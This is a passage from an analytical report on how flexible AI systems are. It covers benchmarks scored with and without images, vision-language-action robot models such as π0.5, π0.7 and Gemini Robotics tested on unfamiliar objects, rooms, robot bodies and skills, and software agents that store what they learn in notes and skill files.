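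Asadi and colleagues claim that, for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy that images added, but the counts behind the table don't fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. Some of the accuracy without images is also luck, since MicroVQA has five options per question and random guessing would get 20%.

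The last column gives scores on the questions left after Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, about three quarters of each benchmark. This filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck and leaves those on which its best guess is wrong. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the remaining microscopy questions, so the large drops probably make the models' vision look worse than it is.

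On MMMU-Pro, however, both models correctly answered about 70% of the questions that none of the three had got right without images, so they must have used the pictures for many of these. Asadi and colleagues' results show that neither a high score on an image benchmark nor a convincing description of the image is enough to establish visual understanding. Developers should also report the score without images, so that readers can see how much the pictures added.

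### How one model can be both versatile and bad at seeing

The results of the two main experiments don't strictly conflict, because Wiedemer and colleagues tested a model that generates videos, while the main BabyVision test was for models that answer in words. But the same mix of strengths and weaknesses also appears within a single model. Veo 3 could edit a photograph and animate a robot, yet it did worse than chance at reflecting an object.

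Part of the explanation is that tasks differ in how much error they allow. Thousands of different videos would satisfy a request to roll a burrito, and a small mistake in any of them would hardly matter. But a model tracing a line through a tangle has to reach the one correct end. If it has a 90% chance of following the line correctly at each crossing, it has a 59% chance of getting past five crossings and a 35% chance of getting past ten. A moderate weakness in perception can therefore do little harm on most tasks but make the model fail at a few that people find trivial.

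Knowledge can also make up for poor perception. A model that recognises the subject of a medical question can often infer the answer from the patient's symptoms, as the tests without images showed. BabyVision removes most of that help. Models that have knowledge but perceive poorly are nearly the reverse of young children, who learn to follow objects and judge shapes before they can read.

Training on similar problems helps overall, but not on every type of problem. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 1,400 questions like those in BabyVision. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its visual tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training mainly encouraged longer written reasoning, which does little to help a model follow a line.

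He and colleagues found a similar limit in video models. They compared an open-source model, Wan2.2, with a version trained on a million synthetic visual puzzles. On benchmark tasks with the same structure as the training puzzles, the average score rose from 15.3% to 55.8%. On tasks with a different structure, it rose only from 29.2% to 35.4%, and an older Wan model's score fell. When asked to untie a knot, the retrained Wan2.2 broke far fewer rules than before but was hardly any better at untying it.

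## Robot models on unfamiliar objects, rooms and tasks

A robot has to clear a table even if a plate slips or a drawer sticks, while a video model only has to show a hand clearing it. Developers also have less data for training robots, because the web has plenty of text and pictures but few records of how robots moved their joints. They therefore tend to start with a model already trained on web data and then train it to control a robot. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, and Google DeepMind have each built a series of such models and tested them on things that were not in their training data.

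### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a Physical Intelligence model with two main parts:

- **A pretrained vision-language model**, which has learned from the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. It receives the robot's camera images, the positions of its joints and the user's command.
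- **An action expert**, a smaller network that produces the movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 50 sets of target positions, enough for one second of movement.

Given the command "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements for it. Black and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities:

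P(movements, subtask | observation, command) = P(movements | observation, subtask) × P(subtask | observation, command)

The movements depend on the subtask but not on the original command, so the model can learn to choose subtasks and to perform them from different data. Web pictures and people's spoken advice help it choose a sensible subtask, while recordings of other robots help it carry one out.

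The robot models learn mostly by imitation. People steer robots by remote control, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce the recorded movements. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including stationary arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and captioned pictures from the web.

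GPT-4's general knowledge was not enough to plan the robot's work well. When Black and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the subtasks from a list of common ones, the robot did worse than with any other method they tried. It did best when π0.5 chose the subtasks, even better than when a human expert did. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a newer model might do better.

### Five kinds of novelty

Suppose developers have trained a two-armed robot to put plates in the sink in a hundred kitchens. They could then test it on something unfamiliar in five ways:

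- **A new object:** the robot has to pick up a funnel.
- **A new room:** it has to do the same job in a kitchen it has never seen.
- **A new instruction:** someone asks for "the thing I would use to eat soup" instead of the spoon.
- **A new body:** the same model has to control longer, heavier arms.
- **A new skill:** the robot has to do something that none of its recordings show, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee maker.

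Of these, a new skill comes closest to testing cognitive flexibility, because the robot has to work out what to do. The others mostly require it to adapt a job it already knows. In every case, something missing from the robot recordings can still appear in the model's web training data.

### New rooms and new objects

π0.5 was mainly a test of new rooms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's announcement, says that the goal was to handle new settings, not to learn new skills. The four main test tasks were putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. All four were in the training data.

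Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, and gave the robots ten attempts at each of three tasks. They awarded points for each step. In the dishes task, the robot got one point for picking up each of four dishes and one for putting each in the sink, so it scored 75% if it picked up all four but dropped two on the way. The scores therefore measure progress through a task, not how often the robot finished it. They report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in all three homes, on tasks that often took two to five minutes. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

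To test the effect of the number of training homes, researchers trained versions of a robot model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of different examples, so only the variety of places changed. Average performance on four tasks in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained in the test rooms themselves, so unfamiliar rooms were barely a handicap for these tasks.

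This result also depended on training data from other robots, other tasks and the web. Without that data, a model trained on the same 104 locations did much worse. A model trained in the test rooms without it also did much worse, so the broader data helped more than practice in the test rooms.

To test the robot on new objects, Black and colleagues put five items on a counter and told it which one to move. They placed that item further away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. The new types of object included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. Physical Intelligence reports success rates for the full model and for versions trained without some of the data.

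| Training data | Known types of object | New types of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

All the new types of object went into a drawer, whereas the score for known types is an average over a drawer task and a sink task, so the higher score on new types doesn't show that novelty helped. Comparing the scores down each column is more informative. Removing the web data made almost no difference with known types but lowered the score by 20 points with new ones. Black and colleagues suggest that the web data had taught the model what such objects are.

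If so, a funnel was new to the robot recordings but not to the model. This is still useful transfer, because the model combined knowledge from pictures with movements it had learned on other objects. It needed both, and removing recordings of other robots reduced its performance the most.

### New instructions

After π0.5, Physical Intelligence built π0.6 and used reinforcement learning to retrain copies of it for single jobs, such as making espresso. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, a single model that matched these specialists. This result is an advance more in range than in flexibility, because π0.7 was trained on recordings of the specialists at work and did worse without such recordings.

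π0.7 also differs from π0.5 in how its developers label the training data. Each recording can carry a note of its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The model can then learn from clumsy or failed attempts without copying them, because the prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes when the robot is working. In a laundry experiment, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model when it had these labels, but could make it worse when it didn't. The prompt can also include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates as the robot works.

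Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from training, with 14 sequences of three to six instructions. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6 did. But the training data was so broad that the researchers could not easily say how new the instructions were.

They therefore tried instructions that contradicted the training data. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. π0.7 could do the opposite when asked, while the older models struggled. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the recordings only showed food going from fridge to microwave, but it needed the generated pictures to do this. A robot that only repeated what it usually did in a given scene would have failed both tests, so passing them is better evidence of flexibility than following ordinary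 instructions in a new kitchen.

### New robot bodies

The same model, π0.7, can often do a job with a robot that has never done it before. In the hardest case that Ai and colleagues report, the model folded shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier than the arms they had used to record laundry folding. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who also had not folded shirts with the UR5e, controlled the arms remotely and succeeded 80.6% of the time.

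π0.7 didn't simply replay the movements it had learned. On the smaller robot, operators usually tilted the gripper to trap the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped from directly above, which suited the position of the arms. In another task, operators of the smaller robot used one arm to hold a bag open while the other put a shirt in. π0.7 did it with a single, taller UR5e arm.

However, π0.7 had already trained on folding and on other jobs done with UR5e arms, such as putting a bag in a backpack, so only the combination was new. It may have learned to grip from above in those UR5e jobs. As in SIMA 2's tests, the human figure covers only first attempts, before people had much chance to improve.

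In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could apply what it learned on one robot to another. SMARTmania's *Gemini AI najdete i v humanoidních robotech*, a Czech news report, says that tasks trained on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, also worked on a two-armed Franka robot and on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. These robots differ more than the two arms in the shirt test, so the claim is broader, but there is less evidence for it. SMARTmania gives no success rates and notes that Google did not discuss reliability in detail.

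Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA, works with a second model that plans. If the robot has to sort waste, the planner can look up the local recycling rules online and turn them into steps for the VLA. This helps with a new instruction when the robot lacks information, but not when it cannot make the required movement.

### Tasks the robot was never taught

The most ambitious claims about π0.7 concern new skills. It could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe a pair of headphones, although Ai and colleagues had collected no robot data for these tasks. They put success rates at 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar tasks.

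This ability depended on varied training data. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of the robot data, performance on unfamiliar short tasks fell substantially. Removing a random 20%, which left the same amount of data, reduced performance far less.

The best-known example is longer. Ai and colleagues wanted the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and it learned to do this in three stages:

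1. **A single command.** The robot made a few false starts and did part of the task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) calls this "a reasonable attempt", while The Decoder counts it as a failure.
2. **Coaching.** A person told the robot each step, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", and it performed much better.
3. **Retraining on the coaching.** Ai and colleagues used the person's instructions from several sessions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as it had with a coach.

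Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it, but not the number of attempts.

The person therefore supplied most of the plan. π0.7 turned instructions for a largely unfamiliar appliance into suitable movements, which earlier models generally could not do. But working out the steps is a large part of using an unfamiliar appliance, and the robot could not reliably do that until its developers had retrained it on the correct steps. Teaching the robot this way took little work because nobody had to record new movements. A stronger test of flexibility would be whether coaching on the air fryer let the robot use another appliance with less help.

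It is also unclear how unfamiliar the air fryer was. Physical Intelligence searched its recordings and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in a home. It found more examples in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company argues that all of these look quite different from what the robot did in the test, so π0.7 must have combined skills from several sources.

That is plausible, but many parts of the task were probably familiar. Pulling out an air fryer's basket is much like opening a drawer, and a sweet potato is no harder to grip than many other objects. Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot be certain which tasks are truly unseen, because such a large dataset may contain related skills. "Never taught" here means that nobody deliberately collected examples of the task.

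π0.7 appears to be the latest model that Physical Intelligence has named. In October 2026, the company began offering its newest models to outside developers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers upload recordings of their own task, retrain the model on them and then run it on their robots. The company says that its general models reduce the data needed for a new job. They evidently don't remove the need for it in commercial use. Later that month, Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, quoted the company as saying that real-world robotic applications "are not easy".

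### Reliability in a Mercedes-Benz factory

Parada introduced the first Gemini Robotics model, which Google DeepMind built on Gemini 2.0, in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*. Version 2 followed in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind (2026), it was the first in the series to control a whole humanoid, which let the Apollo 2 robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf.

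Its success rates varied greatly with the hand and the task, as Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports.

| Robot hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five fingers | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Simple gripper | Inserting parts precisely | 89.6% |
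| | Arranging various tools | 78.9% |
| | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |

These figures measure dexterity, and Humanoid.guide does not say which tasks, if any, were new to the model. The two light-bulb results show that a robot can do one task well and still fail at a related one that people would expect it to manage. The robot unscrewed a bulb nine times out of ten but usually failed to screw one in, which requires lining up the thread.

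Google announced version 2.5 in November 2026. It tested the model on about 200 tasks, including tying a bow and measuring liquid with a pipette, and reported success rates 30–100% higher than before. This is presumably a relative increase, so a task that had worked 40% of the time would now work 52–80% of the time.

Apollo 2 robots achieved a 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz, but reports differ on what task they performed. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays an article in Ars Technica, says that the robots assembled car components at several European factories. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a Russian-language summary of Google's announcement, describes a pilot project in which the robots took parts from shared containers and sorted them into trays in the order needed for a particular car on the production line. The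 task was probably sorting, since kv.by's account is more detailed and closer to Google's own.

Neither report says whether the 96% refers to parts or complete trays. If it refers to parts, and a tray holds 20, the robot would fill about 44% of trays without an error (0.96²⁰), assuming errors are independent. UA.News reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult.

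A high success rate in a real factory is good evidence that the robot can do useful work. It also has to handle some variety, because different cars need different parts. But its developers could prepare for the job in advance, and neither report says how much training they did on it. Conventional industrial machines are also extremely reliable at jobs they were designed for. Testing the robot's flexibility in this pilot would require changing the job, for example by introducing an unfamiliar part or a different kind of tray, and measuring success before any retraining.

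Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. π0.7, a general model, matched several specialized models on tasks it had trained for, which suggests that the trade-off is not always so sharp. But its success rate fell on new tasks.

### Tests by outsiders

Nearly all these results come from the companies that built the models. They chose the tasks, ran the robots and judged the outcomes. Exame points out that the field has no widely accepted test that outsiders could use to check Physical Intelligence's claims.

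In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) attempted to provide an outside check on robot models. Evaluators at seven academic institutions compared models two at a time on the same type of robot arm, and the researchers combined the results into a single ranking. They began with more than 600 paired trials of seven models. Because the evaluators work in different places and choose varied tasks, the comparisons test new rooms, objects and instructions together, but not new types of robot. By 17 July 2026, RoboArena had grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 attempts, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

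RoboArena's ranking relies on volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams did not finish the evaluations they had agreed to do. RoboArena now marks models that have had few trials, including one that was competing for first place at the time. RoboArena is also not entirely independent of Physical Intelligence, since Karl Pertsch worked on both RoboArena and the company's π0.5 and π0.7 models. The ranking only compares models with each other, so a highly ranked model may still perform poorly.

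NVIDIA publishes absolute success rates for its own benchmark, RoboLab, and says models rank similarly there and in RoboArena. In June 2026, π0-FAST, an older Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 23.3%, 8.8% and 6.4% of attempts on the three groups of tests. The original π0 succeeded in 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5%. NVIDIA also includes its own models, which could be a conflict of interest, but its GR00T N1.6 did little better than π0, at 10.0%, 5.0% and 2.7%.

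These scores show how poorly a model presented as general can perform on tasks its developers did not choose. They do not contradict the claims for π0.7, because these models were near the bottom of a table of 21 and both π models are older than π0.5. No independent test of π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2.5 appears to have been published. Outsiders may soon be able to test Physical Intelligence's newest models, which the company has begun to let other developers use.

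## Agents that keep what they learn in notes and skill files

Physical Intelligence's robot could load an air fryer on its own only after its developers retrained it on a person's coaching. Many software agents instead keep what they learn by writing notes, instructions or code to files and reading them back on later tasks, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers disagree about whether such files can replace the kind of learning that lets a person get steadily better at a job.

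### Voyager's library of working programs

Many later systems resemble Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in *Voyager* (2023). It used GPT-4 to play *Minecraft* and learned by repeating a cycle:

1. **Proposing a task.** GPT-4 read a description of the character's possessions, surroundings and past results, and suggested something slightly harder than before, such as making a stone pickaxe.
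2. **Writing code.** Voyager looked up the stored programs that best matched the task. GPT-4 then wrote a new program, which could call the old ones.
3. **Checking the result.** The game ran the program and returned any errors. A second GPT-4 prompt judged whether the character had done the task and, if not, explained what had gone wrong so that GPT-4 could try again.
4. **Storing the program.** If the program worked, Voyager saved it with a short description for later searches.

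Programs in the library could call one another, so the library grew more powerful over time. A program for mining diamonds, for example, could use an earlier one for making an iron pickaxe. The researchers also put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it tasks it had not done before. It finished them in fewer rounds with its library than without it, so the stored programs did transfer to new tasks, though only within *Minecraft*.

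Voyager also had a lot of help. GPT-4 had already learned much about *Minecraft* in training, and people supplied a software library with functions for moving and digging. GPT-4's programming interface accepted only text at the time, so Voyager received information such as a list of nearby blocks and didn't have to recognise a tree from an image. An agent that works from pictures needs notes on what to look for as well as what to do.

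### XSkill, which takes notes on pictures

*XSKILL* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that answer questions about images. The agents can run code to rotate, crop or enhance a picture, and on some tasks they can also search the web. The system keeps two kinds of notes. An "experience" is a short piece of advice for a specific condition, such as turning an upside-down image the right way up before looking for objects in it. A "skill" is a longer document with a sequence of steps and reusable code.

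To collect these notes, the agent attempts each of 100 practice tasks several times. A second model receives the attempts, the pictures and the correct answer. It records what the agent saw at each decision, compares the successful attempts with the failures, and writes down what made the difference. It also merges notes that say nearly the same thing and replaces specific names with placeholders, so the advice can apply to other tasks.

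When a new picture and question arrive, XSkill breaks the problem into parts, such as handling a dark image or comparing two shapes. For each part, it finds the three stored experiences closest in meaning. The second model then uses the new picture to remove advice that doesn't apply and rewrite the rest to fit. It trims the skill document in the same way. Both go into the prompt as suggestions that the agent can ignore.

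Jiang and colleagues compared models using XSkill with the same models using the same tools but no notes. The scores are average success rates over four benchmarks.

| Model | Tools only | With XSkill | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.9% | 28.6% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.6% | 40.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.6% | 23.2% | 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 19.6% | 23.7% | 4.2 |

The two OpenAI models used notes that Gemini 3 Flash had collected, so one model's experience helped another company's models. The gains were uneven. More than half of Gemini 3 Flash's average improvement came from one benchmark, TIR-Bench, where its success rate rose from 32.4% to 47.8%. GPT-5-mini improved only from 24.3% to 24.5% on VisualToolBench.

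Some of the benefit came from avoiding basic mistakes. On VisualToolBench, 29.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tool calls produced errors when it had only experiences, compared with 15.3% when it had only skills, mostly because the skills contained working code. The experiences had more effect on which tool it chose. On a search benchmark, they raised image searches from 15.4% to 24.6% of its tool calls.

Jiang and colleagues tested XSkill on unfamiliar tasks by giving it notes from one benchmark and running it on another without any practice there. It beat agents without notes and three other note-keeping methods, including Agent-KB, which it led by an average of two to three points. The notes did transfer, but the benchmarks in each pair were similar, with both testing either image manipulation or visual search.

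The paper's title mentions continual learning, but the experiments had one round of practice followed by one round of testing. They also relied on practice tasks with known answers. An agent at work often doesn't find out whether it was right, and XSkill's notes might be much worse if the second model had to guess whether an answer was correct.

### Notes that contain pictures

XSkill uses images to write its notes, but the notes are text. *MMSkills* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds screenshots to the notes. Each skill contains a written procedure, pictures of the important moments, the conditions for using each step, and signs that the step has worked. The researchers tested these skills on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs.

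| Model | No skills | Text-only skills | Skills with screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1% | 40.8% | 50.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 39.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.3% | 28.6% | 39.2% |

Text-only skills made Gemini 3.1 Pro perform worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can have instructions for the right operation but fail to detect that a dialog box isn't ready for it. If pictures are added, a model may plan around the old screenshot instead of the live screen. MMSkills therefore uses a separate, temporary prompt to compare the two and give the main agent a few lines of advice.

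Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks that involved several programs fell from 32.0% to 24.1% with the illustrated skills. Other models improved on those tasks, so the drop may be specific to Gemini. MMSkills built its skills from public recordings of other tasks rather than from the agent's own work, so they are closer to an illustrated manual than to lessons learned from experience.

### Skills written by people and by the agents themselves

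*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents complete professional tasks. A skill here is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The study tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks with automatic checks. With skills written by people, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, though the benefit depended heavily on the field.

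| Field | Without skills | With human-written skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Media production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
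| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

Li and colleagues think skills helped most where the models' training had covered specialised procedures poorly, and least in fields such as software, which it had covered well. Short instructions also worked much better than exhaustive ones. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points on average.

The overall gain probably overstates how much skills would help on an arbitrary task, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The gain is still good evidence that agents can use expertise people give them, but the people who wrote the skills had already worked out the procedure.

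Skills that the agents wrote for themselves did harm:

| Model and harness | No skills | Agent's own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The experiment tested only a narrow form of self-teaching, so it is weaker evidence against agents that teach themselves than it looks. One session of the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A new session then tried to solve the task with those skills. The first session therefore wrote its advice without any experience of what worked, whereas Voyager saved a program only after it had succeeded.

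Some of the failures had little to do with the quality of the advice. In ten of the dozen attempts by the Codex and Gemini agents that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skills. Claude Code sometimes used up the effort it needed for the task on writing skills. When an agent did use its own skill, a mistake in it could cause a serious error. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, so the agent converted the measurements and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept millimetres, so this example is less clear-cut.

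*SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that the two figures are not comparable because the tasks, skills and instructions changed between versions. Neither version showed any gain from agents writing their own instructions in advance.

SkillsBench also makes the agent's job easier by supplying only relevant skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes tests on 84 SkillsBench tasks in which agents had to pick the useful skills from a set that included irrelevant ones, or search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially even though the right skills were available. An agent that accumulates notes for years would face the same problem with its own files.

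### Learning new rules from the context

A note helps only if the model can learn from what it reads. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models material they could not have learned in training. Experts invented some of it, such as a fictional country's legal system, with precedents, or a programming language with its own syntax. For the rest, they altered real facts and documents or used obscure or very recent sources. The model then had to decide a legal case, write a program or follow a procedure using what it had just read.

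The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on 500 such texts, which contain everything the model needs. When Dou and colleagues removed the text, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, which confirms that remembered knowledge was of little use.

With the text, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. Developers have replaced these models since the tests in February 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what Astra or Opus 5.5 could do.

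The scoring is also strict. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and the model gets no credit unless it meets all of them, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement, it would fully solve about a quarter of tasks of that size (0.92^16.6). GPT-5.1 may therefore have learned far more from the texts than its 23.7% score suggests. However, mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so it probably met fewer than 92% of the individual requirements.

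Dou and colleagues found that models did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to discover a pattern in experimental data or reason about a simulated environment. The models did better at applying a rule stated in the text. This matters for agents that learn from records of their past attempts, because those records usually contain results but no rules. The study also found that many errors came from models ignoring what the text said.

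Organising the material better didn't solve the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods gave only limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt. The texts average 10,400 tokens and none exceeds 65,000, well within leading models' limits. The models failed even though the prompt contained the relevant facts, so a longer context window would not have helped.

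### Whether a general system needs continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to AGI. People are useful at work mainly because they pick up context, notice their own failures and improve over months, whereas a language model does not improve after its first day, however much feedback its user gives. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, sending them away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which would not teach anyone to play.

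Two researchers made related arguments on his podcast later that year. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that language models learn to imitate what people say but don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He thinks an intelligent system should learn all the time, with no separate training phase. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI is about a decade away because models still lack several abilities, including continual learning. He considers it a serious defect that a user can't tell a model something and rely on it to remember.

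The argument applies to both families of AGI definition, because a system that can't build up skill with experience does not match human learning and will also struggle in jobs that take a person a year to learn. But the argument holds only if general ability requires lasting learning during use and a model with fixed weights can't learn that way.

The usual objection to the second claim is that a long context can hold weeks of correspondence, notes can carry the important parts forward, and developers can retrain the model every few months on whatever it still does badly. Jiang and colleagues argue similarly that retraining for each field is expensive and adapts poorly as tools change, while notes avoid both problems. Patel had anticipated this objection and thought that written summaries might work for programming, which is already text, but would be brittle for other skills.

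**Evidence that notes can work**

The best test of the disagreement is Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which an agent plays the opening part of an obscure wilderness board game ten times. The agent has the rulebook but must find out which 21 objectives count, and only its last two games are scored. The record of play is far too long for its context, so it can keep what it learns only in its notes and in automatic summaries. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing the agent's score with that of an agent that plays only two games.

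In July 2026, practice either made no measurable difference to models' performance or made it worse. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Epoch AI reports that frontier models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human, but its comparison group was 13 people recruited through its staff's networks.

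Chandra and colleagues found that an agent could use what it learned on easy simulated physics puzzles to solve harder ones. The agent experimented on the easier puzzles and wrote skills that recorded which strategies had worked and which mistakes it kept making. These skills raised its success rate on the harder catapult puzzle from 11% to 44%, without any practice on that puzzle. When GPT-6 Astra could practise on examples of the two hardest puzzles, its success rate rose from almost zero to 100% on one and 76% on the other, with no change to its weights.

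**Evidence that they fall short.** Other findings support Patel's doubts about summaries. An independent audit of the board-game test in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes. When Epoch AI extended practice from ten games to 18, the extra games helped little, although a person can need dozens to master the game. Epoch AI stopped the longer runs in September, before it reported Opus 5.5's gain, so the newest models might have used the extra practice better.

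*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of related jobs, including fixing faults in one body of code and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Keeping the earlier work in the context worked better than using systems designed to manage memory. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.196 with its earlier work in the context and 0.132 with a notepad. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 also scored lower than keeping the earlier work in the context (0.148 against 0.189), but it improved more over its own baseline without memory (0.224 against 0.189). All these models are older than the ones that learned the board game.

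This result favours long contexts and counts against notes, but only while the record still fits. Agents also seem to get less out of each additional hour. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, tracked five models for 12 hours on 134 tasks and fitted their average scores to a curve:

score after t hours = ceiling ÷ (1 + (T ÷ t)^β)

Here T is the time the model takes to reach half its ceiling, and β sets how sharply the curve rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling was 55, T was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. By this formula, it scores 30 after one hour and 51 after twelve. Another twelve hours would add only about two points, though that estimate extrapolates beyond the data. People also level off when they repeat a task, but they can practise for months, while Opus 4.8 made most of its improvement within a working day.

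Retraining adds lasting skill, as it did for SIMA 2 in the game *ASKA*. But developers decide when to retrain, they do it between versions, and it usually takes many examples. A developer's next model may be better at accounting in general but still lack information about how a particular office keeps its books. For that, an agent still depends on its context and notes.

A model with fixed weights now seems able to learn some things on the job. Agents have learned an unfamiliar game over several attempts and carried skills over to a harder puzzle. The experiments do not yet show an agent improving for weeks across different kinds of work, which is what Patel had in mind.

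### Changing the weights during use

Sutton would prefer that a system instead keep changing its weights as it works. The main obstacle is forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on a new task changes those weights to reduce mistakes on that task, and nothing stops the change from damaging an old skill unless the training also includes old examples. Earlier cases include the language models that got worse at mathematics and programming after learning card games, and SIMA 2, which got worse at answering science questions.

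Adding a note leaves the model's other abilities intact, which is one reason Chandra and colleagues keep the weights fixed. But an agent can still lose what it has stored. Chandra and colleagues cap the number of skills their agent can keep, and when XSkill has too many notes, it deletes those it rates as low quality, so a wrong rating can remove a useful note.

Researchers have tried several ways to update weights without this damage:

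- **Test-time training** usually avoids lasting damage by resetting the weights after each task. The system then loses the new skill as well, so this is adaptation to one task and not continual learning.
- **Self-editing models** write their own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), researchers at MIT had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it, and train on the result. It learned through reinforcement learning to write material that made this training work. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the passage in front of it, rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the updates accumulated, it got worse at questions about earlier passages.
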